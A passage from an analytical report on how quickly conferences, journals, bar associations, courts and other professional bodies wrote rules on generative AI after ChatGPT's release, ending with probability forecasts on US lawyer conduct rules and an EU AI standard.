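The scientists also had their own reasons to act. Many feared that legislators would act if they did not, and Berg's group wanted the research to continue. The Asilomar organisers kept the question narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, which no conference could have agreed on in four days. The precautions were graded, so almost everyone could keep working in some form. An outright ban would probably have met much stronger resistance.

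Scientists voluntarily paused their work in 1974, before NIH had any rule to enforce, which counts against the view that NIH's funding explains the speed of adoption. The money seems to have mattered more afterwards, when competition between laboratories would have made a purely voluntary limit hard to keep. Because the rules were tied to funding, companies without NIH grants were free to ignore them, though many said they would comply. Bills in Congress to extend the guidelines to everyone failed in the late 1970s. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1978 as the feared accidents did not happen, which it could do through the same short procedure.

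For AI, research funders, journals and conferences are the nearest counterparts to the photography contest. They can attach a condition to the next grant round or call for papers, as the contest did with its entry rules, without balloting the people it will bind. These conditions apply only to people who want the grant or the publication, so rules for other doctors, lawyers and engineers have to come from slower bodies.

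## How fast professions have written rules on generative AI

Conferences and journals moved fastest. The first binding rule on generative AI came one month (counting in whole months) after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Some of the largest professional bodies still had no binding rule four years after the release.

### Conferences, journals and universities

In early January 2023 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI research conference, banned papers containing text written by a language model, unless the text was part of an experiment. After researchers objected, the organisers explained that authors could still use such tools to edit their own writing. The rule was binding, since papers that broke it could be rejected, but the organisers said they would not run automated checks on submissions that year. Athletics similarly banned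 doping in 1928 without having a test for it.

The journals Nature and Science announced rules before the end of January. Neither would accept an AI system as an author, because a program cannot take responsibility for a paper. Nature let authors use language models if they disclosed it, but Science banned generated text and treated a breach as scientific misconduct. Science's editors wrote the ban in two months and dropped it about ten months later, in November of that year, asking for disclosure instead.

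Other leading journals soon followed. Ganjavi, Eppler and colleagues (2024) reviewed instructions to authors in a BMJ study and found that 87 of the 100 highest-ranked journals had guidance on generative AI by October 2023, but only 24 of the 100 largest publishers did. Nearly all the journals and publishers with guidance barred listing AI as an author. Most of the field had acted within ten months if measured by journals, but not if measured by publishers. A sample of famous journals makes the whole field look quick, as a sample of large American cities does for civil service.

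Universities mostly issued advice rather than rules. In a UNESCO survey from mid-2023, fewer than one in ten of about 450 schools and universities had a formal policy or guidance on generative AI. McDonald, Johri and colleagues (2024) studied 116 leading American research universities and found that 63 per cent encouraged its use, while 41 per cent gave detailed guidance for the classroom. Many left the decision to individual instructors, so one course could ban generative AI while another required students to use ChatGPT for an assignment.

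### Advice to lawyers

The State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, published practical guidance on generative AI in November 2023, 12 months after ChatGPT's release. Its ethics committee discussed the subject at four meetings between June and October, according to the State Bar. The committee also surveyed lawyers about their use of the tools and consulted AI experts and founders of AI companies. The work therefore took about five months and began about halfway through the year.

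The Florida Bar issued an ethics opinion in January 2024, 14 months after ChatGPT's release. Under the opinion, lawyers who use generative AI must protect clients' confidential information, supervise the use of the tools, charge reasonable fees and follow the advertising rules. The bar also discussed a June 2023 New York case in which a federal judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited invented cases. The judge nonetheless wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

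The New York State Bar Association, a voluntary body, approved a task force's report and guidelines in April 2024, 16 months after ChatGPT's release. The American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, that July, 20 months after the release. All of these documents are guidance, because they explain how existing duties apply.

Other bodies took much longer. The Alabama State Bar released a formal opinion in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. It encouraged lawyers to use AI but warned them to be open with clients about it and not to inflate their bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. The Rhode Island Supreme Court adopted interim guidelines in June 2026, 43 months after ChatGPT's release. The guidelines do not carry the force of law, according to the court's order, which is reprinted in the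 Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a committee meeting.

The latest date in the record is for an update. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October 2026, after 47 months. The committee had recommended "updated" guidelines, and the association's earlier set was already two and a half years old. Counting only the 2026 date would wrongly make New York one of the slowest states, so a forecaster compiling such dates needs to check whether each document was the body's first.

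California's State Bar also replaced its 2023 guidance. Its board approved the change after staff requested it in May 2026 (Mohebbi and Brewer, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*). The biggest addition covers agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human prompting. Lawyers must not let such a system file pleadings or give legal advice without meaningful supervision, and they must provide more oversight when the system has more freedom. The 2023 guidance was thus out of date before the state had put any of it into its rules for lawyers.

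These bodies largely agree on how lawyers may bill for AI. In Rhode Island, a lawyer who uses AI to finish a two-hour task in one hour may bill for one hour. New York's bar association told lawyers not to bill for time saved by AI or for learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. California and Rhode Island both treat the cost of everyday AI tools as overhead but let lawyers pass on some costs of tools bought for a particular client.

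This agreement is weak evidence that the committees copied one another. Lawyers in every state already had to charge reasonable fees, and billing for hours nobody worked is dishonest with or without AI, so the committees could easily have reached the same answer separately.

### How Florida moved from advice to a binding rule

Florida put AI into its conduct rules much sooner than most states. On 29 August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's release, the Florida Supreme Court (2024) added warnings about generative AI to the official comments on four rules, covering competence, confidentiality and the supervision of lawyers and other staff. The changes took effect on 28 October. The court was unanimous and accepted everything the Florida Bar had proposed on generative AI, according to EDRM's *Florida Takes a Measured Approach to Ethical Guardrails on Generative AI* (2024).

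The comments came seven months after the Florida Bar's opinion, while the ABA opinions in the 2026 package took a median of nine and a half years to become even a proposal. One reason for the difference is that Florida already had a suitable sentence to extend. Its comment on competence had been virtually identical to the ABA's comment on technology, according to eDiscovery Today's *Florida Supreme Court Adopted* (2024). World Press Photo likewise extended an existing ban on added content to AI images.

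Like the ABA's comment on technology, the 2024 changes fall between guidance and a binding rule. The binding text came on 28 May 2026, after 42 months, when the Florida Supreme Court (2026) amended a rule on court filings. Under the amended rule, anyone who signs a document represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and courts can punish the signer if this is false.

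The court acted on its own motion and put the rule into force on 15 June, eighteen days later. It invited comments for 75 days from the date of the opinion, so most of the consultation took place after the rule was binding. A body that can adopt first and consult afterwards can make a rule within weeks, while ISO needs about nine months for an uncontested standard. Almost all of the 42 months therefore passed before the court decided that it needed a rule.

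Several of Florida's judicial circuits had already issued their own orders on AI. The Fifteenth Judicial Circuit, for example, required people who used generative AI on a filing to name the tool and certify that they had checked the result. On the day it amended the filing rule, the state supreme court also overrode these local orders to replace them with one statewide standard, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). As in sport, the rules had varied as they spread, and it took a higher authority to make them uniform.

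The new sentence in the filing rule covers every citation, including one that a lawyer mistyped without using AI. AI prompted the addition, but someone counting AI rules by searching for "artificial intelligence" could easily miss it.

Part 161 of New York's court rules requires lawyers and parties who use AI to understand its capabilities and limits and to make sure that their submissions contain no fictitious authorities (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). The courts first asked for public comment on the proposal. The rule existed by mid-June 2026, so it took at most 43 months.

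### California's two routes

In California, the courts and the legislature took separate routes to binding text, and the legislature got there first.

On 22 August 2025 the California Supreme Court wrote to the State Bar about the Bar's 2023 guidance. The court wanted to ensure that lawyers across the state knew of the guidance. It directed the State Bar to consider moving the guidance's principles into the comments on the conduct rules, and asked it to consider agentic AI as well. The committee approved a first draft on 13 March 2026, nearly seven months later, and took comments until 4 May. It revised the draft on 12 June and opened a second comment round, which closed on 6 August.

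The proposals add or change comments on six rules. The drafts of March and June differ on three of them:

| Rule | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Lawyers must independently review and verify what the technology produces. | Lawyers must use professional judgment about every aspect of its use, including what they put in. |
| Communication | Lawyers must inform clients when AI poses a significant risk or materially affects the work. | Lawyers must evaluate what they need to tell clients about AI. |
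| Confidentiality | Exposing client information to an AI tool counts as revealing it if there is a "material" risk of misuse. | The risk must be "substantial", and lawyers should consider factors such as whether the tool keeps the data. |

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the June text. The committee made the duties on communication and confidentiality looser, or at least less definite. Public comment made the draft more workable for lawyers but added three months to the process.

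The new comments were still pending on 3 September, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026), and they appear to be pending now. If so, this is a censored case, and the court's request has gone unfulfilled for more than fifteen months, of which the two 45-day public comment periods account for only about three. Mohebbi and Brewer point out that the proposals would change only the comments, and that any change to the rules themselves would need the Supreme Court's approval.

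Senate Bill 574 went from introduction to signature in less than nine months. State Senator Thomas Umberg introduced it on 5 January 2026, and the Senate approved it 39–0 that month with no formal opposition, according to Law360's *Bill Regulating Attorney AI Use Passes California Senate* (2026). The Assembly passed it before the session ended on 31 August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, 46 months after ChatGPT's release, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

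The law bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, but they can use it to help with their work. They must keep confidential information out of such systems, take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct any errors. The law also bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decisions to AI. Holland & Knight, a law firm quoted by Carolino (2026) in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, thinks the confidentiality duty may rule out some consumer chatbots.

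The strictest provision requires a lawyer responsible for a court filing to have personally read and verified every citation in it, whether it came from AI, a junior colleague or an old brief. The legislature changed "the attorney responsible" in an earlier version to "an attorney responsible", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. On a natural reading, lawyers who sign a filing together can now divide the checking among themselves.

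The legislature had several advantages over the State Bar. Nobody formally opposed the bill in the Senate, and the legislature had to decide before its session closed at the end of August, whereas the State Bar had no deadline. The drafters could also work from existing guidance by the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts. The bill put that guidance into law, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk*. The European Parliament and national governments similarly amended the AI Act faster than the standards committee could finish its work.

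Bloomberg Law called the bill the first of its kind in the nation. That is fair for a statute on lawyers' use of AI in general, but court rules in Florida and New York were already in force. California's lawyers will be under binding rules in January even though the State Bar has not yet changed its own, so a forecast that considered only the State Bar's rules would have missed this.

The Judicial Council had regulated its own courts first. In July 2025, after 32 months, it adopted a rule requiring courts to have a policy if they let judges and staff use generative AI. It left the details to each court because the technology was changing quickly, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State’s Generative AI Use* (2025). The broad wording made a single statewide rule possible, but policies can vary from court to court.

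### One judge, many judges

American courts wrote rules on generative AI faster when fewer people had to agree. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued an order on his own on 30 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. It required lawyers to certify either that no part of a filing came from generative AI or that a person had checked the generated text against a reliable source. The order was binding only in Starr's courtroom.

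The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above that courtroom, proposed a similar certificate in November 2023. Most of the lawyers who commented opposed it, many arguing that existing rules already made them responsible for what they filed. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024. A list of adopted rules would omit this case, just as histories of photography tend to omit the labelling icon.

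The federal rules of evidence have moved even more slowly. The committee that drafts them took up AI in 2023. It proposed Rule 707, which would cover a program's output, such as an estimate of a car's speed, when a party offers it without an expert to explain it. The output would have to meet the same reliability standard as an expert's testimony. The committee published the draft in August 2025, over the Justice Department's objection, and took comments until February 2026. Because federal rules then go to the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, the draft could not have taken effect before December 2027, five years after ChatGPT's release.

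The same committee drafted a rule on deepfakes (fake recordings or images made with AI) but decided in 2025 not to publish it. Judges had reported very few disputes over such evidence, and the existing rules for proving that evidence is genuine seemed adequate. The committee kept the text ready in case that changed. The Financial Accounting Standards Board had put off addressing crypto-assets for a similar reason.

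Judges have also proposed limits on their own use of generative AI. In January 2026 Andrew Jacobs, a judge on Arizona's court of appeals, asked the state's supreme court to ban it from core judicial work until the end of 2029, so that courts could study it first. The proposal, *R-26-0020 Petition to Add Ariz. R. Supreme Ct. 135*, had drawn a dozen replies by June. The rule would be unusual in having an end date, which would force the court to revisit the subject.

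Courts elsewhere have moved at a similar pace. The Philippine Supreme Court approved a framework for AI in the judiciary on 18 February 2026, after 39 months. The framework applies to courts at every level, court users and outside vendors, according to Manila Bulletin's *Supreme Court adopts AI governance framework for the Judiciary* (2026). In India, a Supreme Court committee has drafted national regulations, which the Calcutta High Court has put out for comment.

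### Enforcement under existing duties

Courts began punishing lawyers for citing fictitious cases well before Florida, New York or California had a binding rule on the subject, whereas enforcement in doping came decades after the ban. The New York judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release and before any of the bar guidance described above. Judges could do this because lawyers already had a duty not to mislead a court, and because the breach is easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists.

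California has since applied its disciplinary system to misuse of AI. In April 2026 the State Bar publicised three cases involving AI misuse and fabricated authorities. In another matter, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*, a State Bar judge refused to allow a lawyer accused of filing fake citations drafted by AI into an alternative discipline programme, and doubted there could be any grounds for doing so.

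Some courts have been more lenient. A Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99 for filing several motions with nonexistent cases and invented quotations. That is one cent below the amount at which the State Bar must be notified, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Under Rhode Island's guidelines, by contrast, even a single incorrect citation may be serious enough that other lawyers have to report it.

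The other duties are much harder to enforce. If a lawyer pastes a client's secrets into a public chatbot, the finished document shows no sign of it, and the client may never find out. The same is true of a lawyer who lets a program make a strategic decision, or who bills two hours for one hour's work. False citations are easy to detect, as the banned swimsuits were, but confidentiality breaches are hard to detect, as EPO was in 1990. The early sanctions are therefore weak evidence of how well regulators will enforce the new rules as a whole.

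### Medicine, accounting and surveying

Medicine followed the same course as law. The American Medical Association, a voluntary body, published principles on AI in November 2023, 12 months after ChatGPT's release. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the regulators that license American doctors, adopted recommendations in April 2024, after 17 months. In its view, a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the resulting care. Neither document binds a doctor unless a state board acts on it.

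Binding rules came from legislators. A California law signed in September 2024, after 22 months, requires clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Newsom signed further protections for doctors' own judgment when they use AI in patient care on 30 September 2026. He signed the law on lawyers the same day.

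The international board that writes the accountants' ethics code published changes on technology in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The board had begun the work well before ChatGPT, so the interval does not measure its speed. The same is true of ISO's standard on AI management. The British audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, is a better guide. It published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, 31 months after ChatGPT's release, and added no new requirements.

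Surveyors have the clearest example of a binding rule that a professional body wrote for its own members. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) published a standard on the responsible use of AI in September 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and it came into force on 9 March 2026. Among other things, members must tell clients in writing when they will use AI and record their judgment of how reliable its output is.

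RICS both represents and regulates surveyors, so it did not have to persuade a court or legislature to adopt its text. It still took nearly three years, which suggests that the split in authority between bar associations and courts was not the only reason binding rules for lawyers took so long.

### Months to each kind of rule

The table lists the main dates in order, including bodies that have issued more than one document.

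| Body | What it issued | Kind of rule | Months from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Ban on generated text in papers | Binding on authors | 1 |
| Nature and Science | Rules on AI authorship | Binding on authors | 2 |
| Judge Starr, Texas | Certificate for filings | Binding in one courtroom | 6 |
| State Bar of California | Practical guidance | Guidance | 12 |
| American Medical Association | Principles | Guidance | 12 |
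| The Florida Bar | Ethics opinion | Guidance | 14 |
| New York State Bar Association | Task force report | Guidance | 16 |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | Recommendations | Guidance | 17 |
| ABA | Formal Opinion 512 | Guidance | 20 |
| Florida Supreme Court | Comments on four conduct rules | Between guidance and binding | 21 |
| California legislature | Notice to patients | Binding | 22 |
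| Financial Reporting Council | Guidance on audits | Guidance | 31 |
| California Judicial Council | Rule on courts' own use | Binding on courts | 32 |
| RICS | Professional standard | Binding | 33 |
| Florida Supreme Court | Rule on filings | Binding | 42 |
| New York courts | Part 161 | Binding | at most 43 |
| Rhode Island Supreme Court | Interim guidelines | Guidance | 43 |
| California legislature | Senate Bill 574 | Binding | 46 |
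| State Bar of California | AI comments on six conduct rules | Pending | more than 48 |

The leading professional bodies gave advice within one to two years. Binding rules for practitioners mostly took about three to four years, but narrower ones came sooner. Conferences, journals and individual judges could bind people at once because they needed nobody else's agreement, but their rules each covered only one venue. California's law on messages to patients covered only one narrow practice.

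Lawyers in three states have both advice and binding rules on generative AI. The binding rules came 28 months after the advice in Florida, at most 27 in New York and 34 in California. In each state, one body gave the advice and another wrote the binding rule. The State Bar of California and The Florida Bar can propose changes, but courts and legislators decide. The delay therefore measures how long a second institution took to become concerned, and the stream of fictitious cases in court filings probably shortened it.

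The one-to-two-year figure for guidance covers only the bodies that acted earliest. Alabama took more than three years, and the table omits bodies that have published nothing. Estimating the typical lag would require the date of first guidance for every state's bar and every licensing board, with those that have published none counted as censored, as in the survival curve for the ABA's comment on technology. The ABA had not put AI into its Model Rules by August 2026, when the New York City Bar committee asked it to. States that want to copy a national text on AI, as most eventually did with the sentence on technology, have so far had only an opinion to work from.

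## Turning the record into a forecast

A forecast of when a profession will regulate AI has to start from the historical lag for the kind of rule in question. The table pools the lags from the earlier sections. For the first two kinds of rule, the lag runs from when practitioners could first get the technology, which for AI means ChatGPT's release. Cases marked unfinished are censored, so their lags are minimums.

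| Kind of rule | Cases | Number | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement or guidance | Earlier technologies | 3 | 8 months to about 5 years | 9 months |
| First statement or guidance | AI advice for lawyers, by state | 50 (21 unfinished) | 12 months to more than 46 | about 42 months |
| Binding rule | Earlier technologies | 9 | 17 months to about 19 years | 5 years 4 months |
| Binding rule | AI, at a single court, journal, conference or contest | 7 | 1 to 39 months | 6 months |
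| Binding rule | AI, across a state or profession | 7 | 22 to 46 months | 42 months |
| Most of the field, from the first rule or model text | Earlier technologies | 2 (1 unfinished) | 4 years 1 month to more than 23 years | too few |
| Most of the field, from ChatGPT's release | AI guidance | 3 (1 unfinished) | under 10 months to about 42 | too few |
| Enforcement, from the binding rule | Earlier technologies | 10 | none to 40 years | 2 years 6 months |
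| Enforcement, from the binding rule | AI | 1 | began before the rule | too few |

The nine earlier binding rules covered, roughly from quickest to slowest, racing swimsuits, EPO, running shoes, recombinant DNA, photographs by members of the news photographers' association, figures in the Journal of Cell Biology, crypto-assets, steroids in athletics, and entries to the World Press Photo contest. Blood transfusions and several other doping cases are missing because they have no release date.

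The state figures for AI advice come from *AI legal regulation by state*, a tracker run by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. By 12 October 2026 it had found documents in 29 states that tell lawyers, or people filing in court, how to use AI. Half the states had such a document by about the end of May 2026. Vaquill warns that a state missing from its tables may still have guidance, so the true median time to a first document is probably shorter.

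These medians are fragile. The median for earlier binding rules is five years and four months if we count crypto-assets from Bitcoin's launch, but three years and four months if we count them from MicroStrategy's first purchase. No case matches the enforcement median of two and a half years. In five of the ten cases officials could check for breaches as soon as they had a rule, and in the other five they waited between five and forty years.

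### Three distortions

Famous cases dominate any list like this one. Doping is famous partly because it took so long to control, and recombinant DNA partly because scientists acted so quickly, so the list probably overrepresents both very slow and very fast responses. The median depends heavily on which cases a researcher remembers. Removing swimsuits and recombinant DNA raises it to 12 years, while removing steroids and crypto-assets instead lowers it to below three.

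Estimates based on well-known bodies overstate how quickly a rule spreads through a field, because those bodies tend to act early, as the leading journals did with their guidance on AI.

Failed proposals disappear from the record, which makes adoption look faster and more certain than it is. Adding one failure, the labelling icon for photographs, to the nine binding rules raises the median to nearly nine years. Proposals on AI have failed too. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed certificate for court filings. In Wisconsin, according to Vaquill, someone petitioned in February 2026 for a new chapter of court rules on generative AI, then asked to withdraw the petition that September.

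Leaving out unfinished cases shortens the estimate for AI, as it did for the technology comment. By the end of 2024, 14 states had published advice on AI, with a median lag of about 16 months. A forecaster who took that as the typical delay would have expected most of the other states to follow by early 2025, but the total did not reach half of all states until more than a year later.

### Which past cases resemble AI

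AI rules may well come faster than the older record suggests. Lawyers could use ChatGPT for free the day it came out, whereas a publisher in 1982 needed an expensive machine to move a pyramid in a photograph. Many professions already had a technology committee or a sentence on technology that they could extend. AI scandals also recur, with courts repeatedly finding invented cases in briefs, whereas National Geographic moved the pyramids only once. According to Vaquill, the law firm Ropes & Gray said in May 2026 that its tracker held more than 550 standing orders, local rules and decisions on generative AI.

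Local rules can also spread upwards. Judge Starr's 2023 order required a certificate about AI use in one Texas courtroom. A year later, the judges of his federal district adopted a rule requiring a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI, and Starr stopped requiring the certificate.

Professional bodies may be slow to adopt AI rules, or may adopt rules that soon go out of date, partly because the technology keeps changing. A committee that writes about chatbots may have to start again on agents. AI also touches nearly every duty a lawyer has. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) lists ten separate rules that a lawyer's use of AI can implicate. Many breaches leave no trace in the finished work. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the federal judiciary's efforts have met disagreement over what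 counts as AI and over the burden on litigators, and that officials are close to shelving a prominent project.

A stronger reason to expect few new rules is that the old ones may be good enough. In January 2024 the general counsel of Louisiana's supreme court wrote on behalf of the justices that the existing rules were "robust and broad enough" for AI in its current forms. After Florida amended its comments that year, Legal Tech Monitor's *Florida's Professional Conduct Rules Now Include AI, But Was It Needed?* (2024) called the change extreme and arguably unnecessary.

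Each view is right about a different kind of rule. Rules on checking citations support the optimists. Oklahoma's highest criminal court, Florida and Connecticut each adopted one between February and June 2026, and all three rules allow sanctions. These rules cover one narrow duty, and a breach is easy to prove.

The record on general conduct rules supports the sceptics. At most three states are known to have added AI to their rules in the four years since ChatGPT's release. Even advice on AI spread only slightly faster than an earlier rule change, reaching half the states after 42 months, seven months less than the median state took to adopt the ABA's comment on technology. If anything, this comparison overstates how quickly states have responded to AI, because advice needs less agreement than a change to the official text.

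There is also some evidence that rules go stale. California replaced its 2023 guidance after 30 months, and New York's bar association updated its guidelines after 31. Florida may be next. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports a proposed advisory opinion, nearly three years after the state's first. Under the proposal, AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment.

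So far, though, committees have mostly responded to outdated advice by issuing newer advice. That may be sensible, because they can do so without reopening the conduct rules. Colorado's drafters also wanted to avoid repeated amendments, so they chose general wording, according to Colorado Lawyer. But general wording imposes few obligations. One lawyer who commented on the proposal, in a letter published by the Colorado Judicial Branch, found it unobjectionable because it contained "no enforceable imperatives".

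The better reference class for a new AI rule is therefore past rules on the same kind of duty, even if they concerned a very different technology. For American lawyers' conduct rules, that means the technology comment.

### Will 25 states name AI in their conduct rules by the end of 2029?

The question is whether, by 31 December 2029, at least 25 US states will have the words "artificial intelligence", or an obvious equivalent such as "generative AI", in their binding conduct rules for lawyers or the official comments on them. Ethics opinions, statutes and rules on court filings do not count.

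#### Counting the adopters

Two states clearly qualify. Florida added generative AI to four comments in August 2024, and Colorado added a comment naming AI in January 2026.

Arkansas is a borderline case. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025) added a paragraph to the preamble in December 2025 in response to the spread of AI. A strict reading would exclude it because a preamble is neither a rule nor a comment. The forecast below counts it, which slightly favours a yes.

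Rhode Island does not qualify, because the Rhode Island Supreme Court (2026) amended its comment without naming AI. California's proposed comments would qualify, but the state's supreme court does not appear to have approved them.

The states that have changed their conduct rules to address AI are easy to miscount. Colorado Judicial Branch papers from April 2025 record a committee member's remark that no state had done so, although Florida had the previous August. Colorado Lawyer later called Colorado the first to adopt AI-specific amendments. Vaquill's tracker lists Colorado's change but omits Florida's and Arkansas's. A reader could also overcount by including Rhode Island on the basis of California Courts Newsroom's *Rhode Island joins states issuing AI rules for lawyers* (2026). One or two more states may well have changed their rules without appearing on any list.

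#### The rate so far and the rate needed

Three states have adopted such text in about 196 state-years since ChatGPT's release, a hazard rate of 1.5 per cent a year. The rate rose to 4 per cent in the twelve months from the start of December 2025, when two of the 49 remaining states adopted it.

To reach 25, 22 of the remaining 47 states would have to adopt in the three years and one month left. If *h* is the yearly hazard rate, the share still without the text at the end has to fall to 25 in 47:

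(1 − h)^3.07 = 25/47, so h is about 19 per cent.

That is nearly five times the past year's rate. At 4 per cent a year, only five or six more states would adopt, for a total of eight or nine.

#### Why the four-year median misleads

The technology comment's median lag was four years and one month. Someone who applied that lag to the ABA's formal opinion on generative AI, issued in July 2024, would expect half the states to have an AI comment by August 2028 and would answer yes with some confidence.

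The median adoption time should not be counted from the date of the ABA's AI opinion, because the median starts from a model comment that any state could copy, and the opinion is advice. Two years and four months after the ABA approved the technology comment, ten states had adopted it. The same length of time after the AI opinion, two or three states have acted, and at least one of them, Florida, did so without a national text.

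#### Adding a model rule

An ABA comment on AI would help, but it would come late. If the ABA adopted one today and states followed at the same pace as before, about 15 more states would have it by the end of 2029, judging by the dates in LawNext's list, bringing the total to about 18.

The ABA seems to have about a 20 per cent chance of adopting a comment on AI by August 2027. None of the changes in its 2026 package concerned AI, and the fastest of the eight opinions behind that package took four years just to become a proposal. But a New York City Bar committee has asked for a national framework, and the ABA can move within months when something in its rules is visibly out of date.

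In that case states would have less than two and a half years to copy it. At the technology comment's pace, about ten would adopt it, for a total of 13. States might be quicker this time, because lawyers and judges have seen the false citations and many committees have already studied AI. At twice the old pace, about 19 would adopt it, for a total of 22, and the chance of reaching 25 would be about one in four. The chance that states move that fast is at most even.

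#### Adding a court mandate

Two state supreme courts, California's and Colorado's, have ordered their own committees to consider the question. California's gave its order in August 2025, and the resulting proposals still appear to be pending. They work AI into existing rules instead of adding a separate one, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). Colorado's gave a similar order after the false citations of 2023, and the amendments took until January 2026.

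The Arkansas Supreme Court published its proposal in June 2025 and adopted it six months later, but that was only the quick part of the process. According to the court, a bar task force and a court subcommittee had already done the preparatory work, and the task force was unanimous. A state that has not assigned the job to anyone by the end of 2027 will probably miss the deadline.

No court or agency normally writes conduct rules for all fifty states, so states adopt mandates one at a time. Kansas has had a committee on AI policy since February 2025 and California has a draft, but this is far short of the 22 states the forecast requires. Without an ABA comment by August 2027, the chance of reaching 25 is about 2 per cent, and most of that accounts for a possible unexpected burst of court orders.

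#### The probability

The calculation has two branches:

- An ABA comment by August 2027, followed by fast adoption: 20% × 50% × 25% = 2.5%
- No ABA comment by then: 80% × 2% = 1.6%

The total is about 4 per cent. Rounding up to 5 per cent allows for states missing from the count and for mistakes in the model, such as its assumption that states decide independently. The next table shows the results of changing one choice at a time.

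| Choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| Forecast as stated | 5% |
| The past year's rate, 4 per cent a year, continues | under 1% |
| The ABA is certain to adopt an AI comment in August 2027 | about 13% |
| Every remaining state adopts at 16 per cent a year from now, the technology comment's average rate | about 30% |
| Filing rules and statutes also count | about 25% |
| The threshold is 10 states, not 25 | about 40% |

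The fourth row is too high to use as a forecast because it assumes that states start copying a text that does not exist, but it is useful as an upper bound. Even if states adopted at the earlier rule's average pace, with no slow start, the probability of a yes would be below 50%.

Counting filing rules and statutes raises the probability fivefold. By that count, seven states already qualify: Florida, Arkansas, Colorado, Oklahoma, Connecticut, New York and California, whose new statute will also require lawyers to tell the court when they have used generative AI in a filing. Around six of the seven acted in the past year, a rate of 12 per cent. If that rate held, the chance of reaching 25 states would be about one in eight. At 16 per cent a year, it would be slightly better than even. The forecast of a quarter is a compromise between the two that allows for some slowdown once the most willing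 states have acted.

Including or excluding Arkansas, by contrast, makes almost no difference. The number of states needed is 22 or 23, and the required rate is about 19 per cent either way.

### A shorter forecast: the European risk-management standard

The next question is whether the European Commission will cite the risk-management standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal before 2 December 2027, when the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring take effect.

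The only close comparison is EN 18286, the quality management standard. At its pace, citation would come four to eight months before the deadline.

The main danger is another large round of objections. If the body has a 70 per cent chance of settling the comments without a second enquiry, and citation then has an 80 per cent chance of coming in time, the chance of making the date this way is 56 per cent. If a second enquiry is needed, the chance of making the date is perhaps 15 per cent. Since a second enquiry has a 30 per cent chance of being needed, this adds four or five points, for a total of about 60 per cent.

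This forecast is much less certain than the one for the states, because it rests on one precedent and three guesses. Again, the probability depends on how the outcome is defined. Adoption by the two standards organisations, without citation, is perhaps 75 per cent likely by the same date. Citation of standards in all ten areas the Commission asked for is perhaps 5 per cent likely, since the Commission has cited only one of the requested standards in the three and a half years since its request.

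### Published forecasts

As forecasts, official timetables for AI rules have been too optimistic. The European AI standards missed both of the Commission's deadlines, and the risk-management standard now looks likely to miss the standards organisations' own target of the end of 2026. Because these dates were partly meant to hurry the drafters, a forecaster should treat them as close to the earliest plausible date.

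Journalists' predictions, such as Robert Ambrogi's undated prediction about the technology comment, are harder to score. Law360's report that federal officials are close to shelving a project, probably the proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, implies a low chance of adoption but gives no probability.

Anyone posting a question on a forecasting platform should settle in advance whether a preamble or a comment counts, whether the text has to use the words "artificial intelligence", and whether the relevant date is when the rule is approved or when it takes effect. The question should also be resolved from the rules themselves, since one that relied on Vaquill's tracker in October 2026 would have given the wrong number of states.

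### What should move the forecast

An ABA vote on an AI comment would be the most important event. The House of Delegates adopted policy in both February and August 2026. A vote in February 2027 should raise the 25-state forecast to perhaps 20 per cent, and one in August 2027 to about 13 per cent. A vote in 2029 would hardly affect the forecast for this deadline but would greatly affect one for 2035.

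Counting adopters allows an earlier check on the forecast. At a steady 19 per cent a year, about 12 states would have adopted by the end of 2027 and 19 by the end of 2028. If fewer than six have adopted by the end of 2027, the forecast should fall below 1 per cent. Published drafts are a better signal than task forces, since a task force can easily produce only a toolkit or another advisory opinion.

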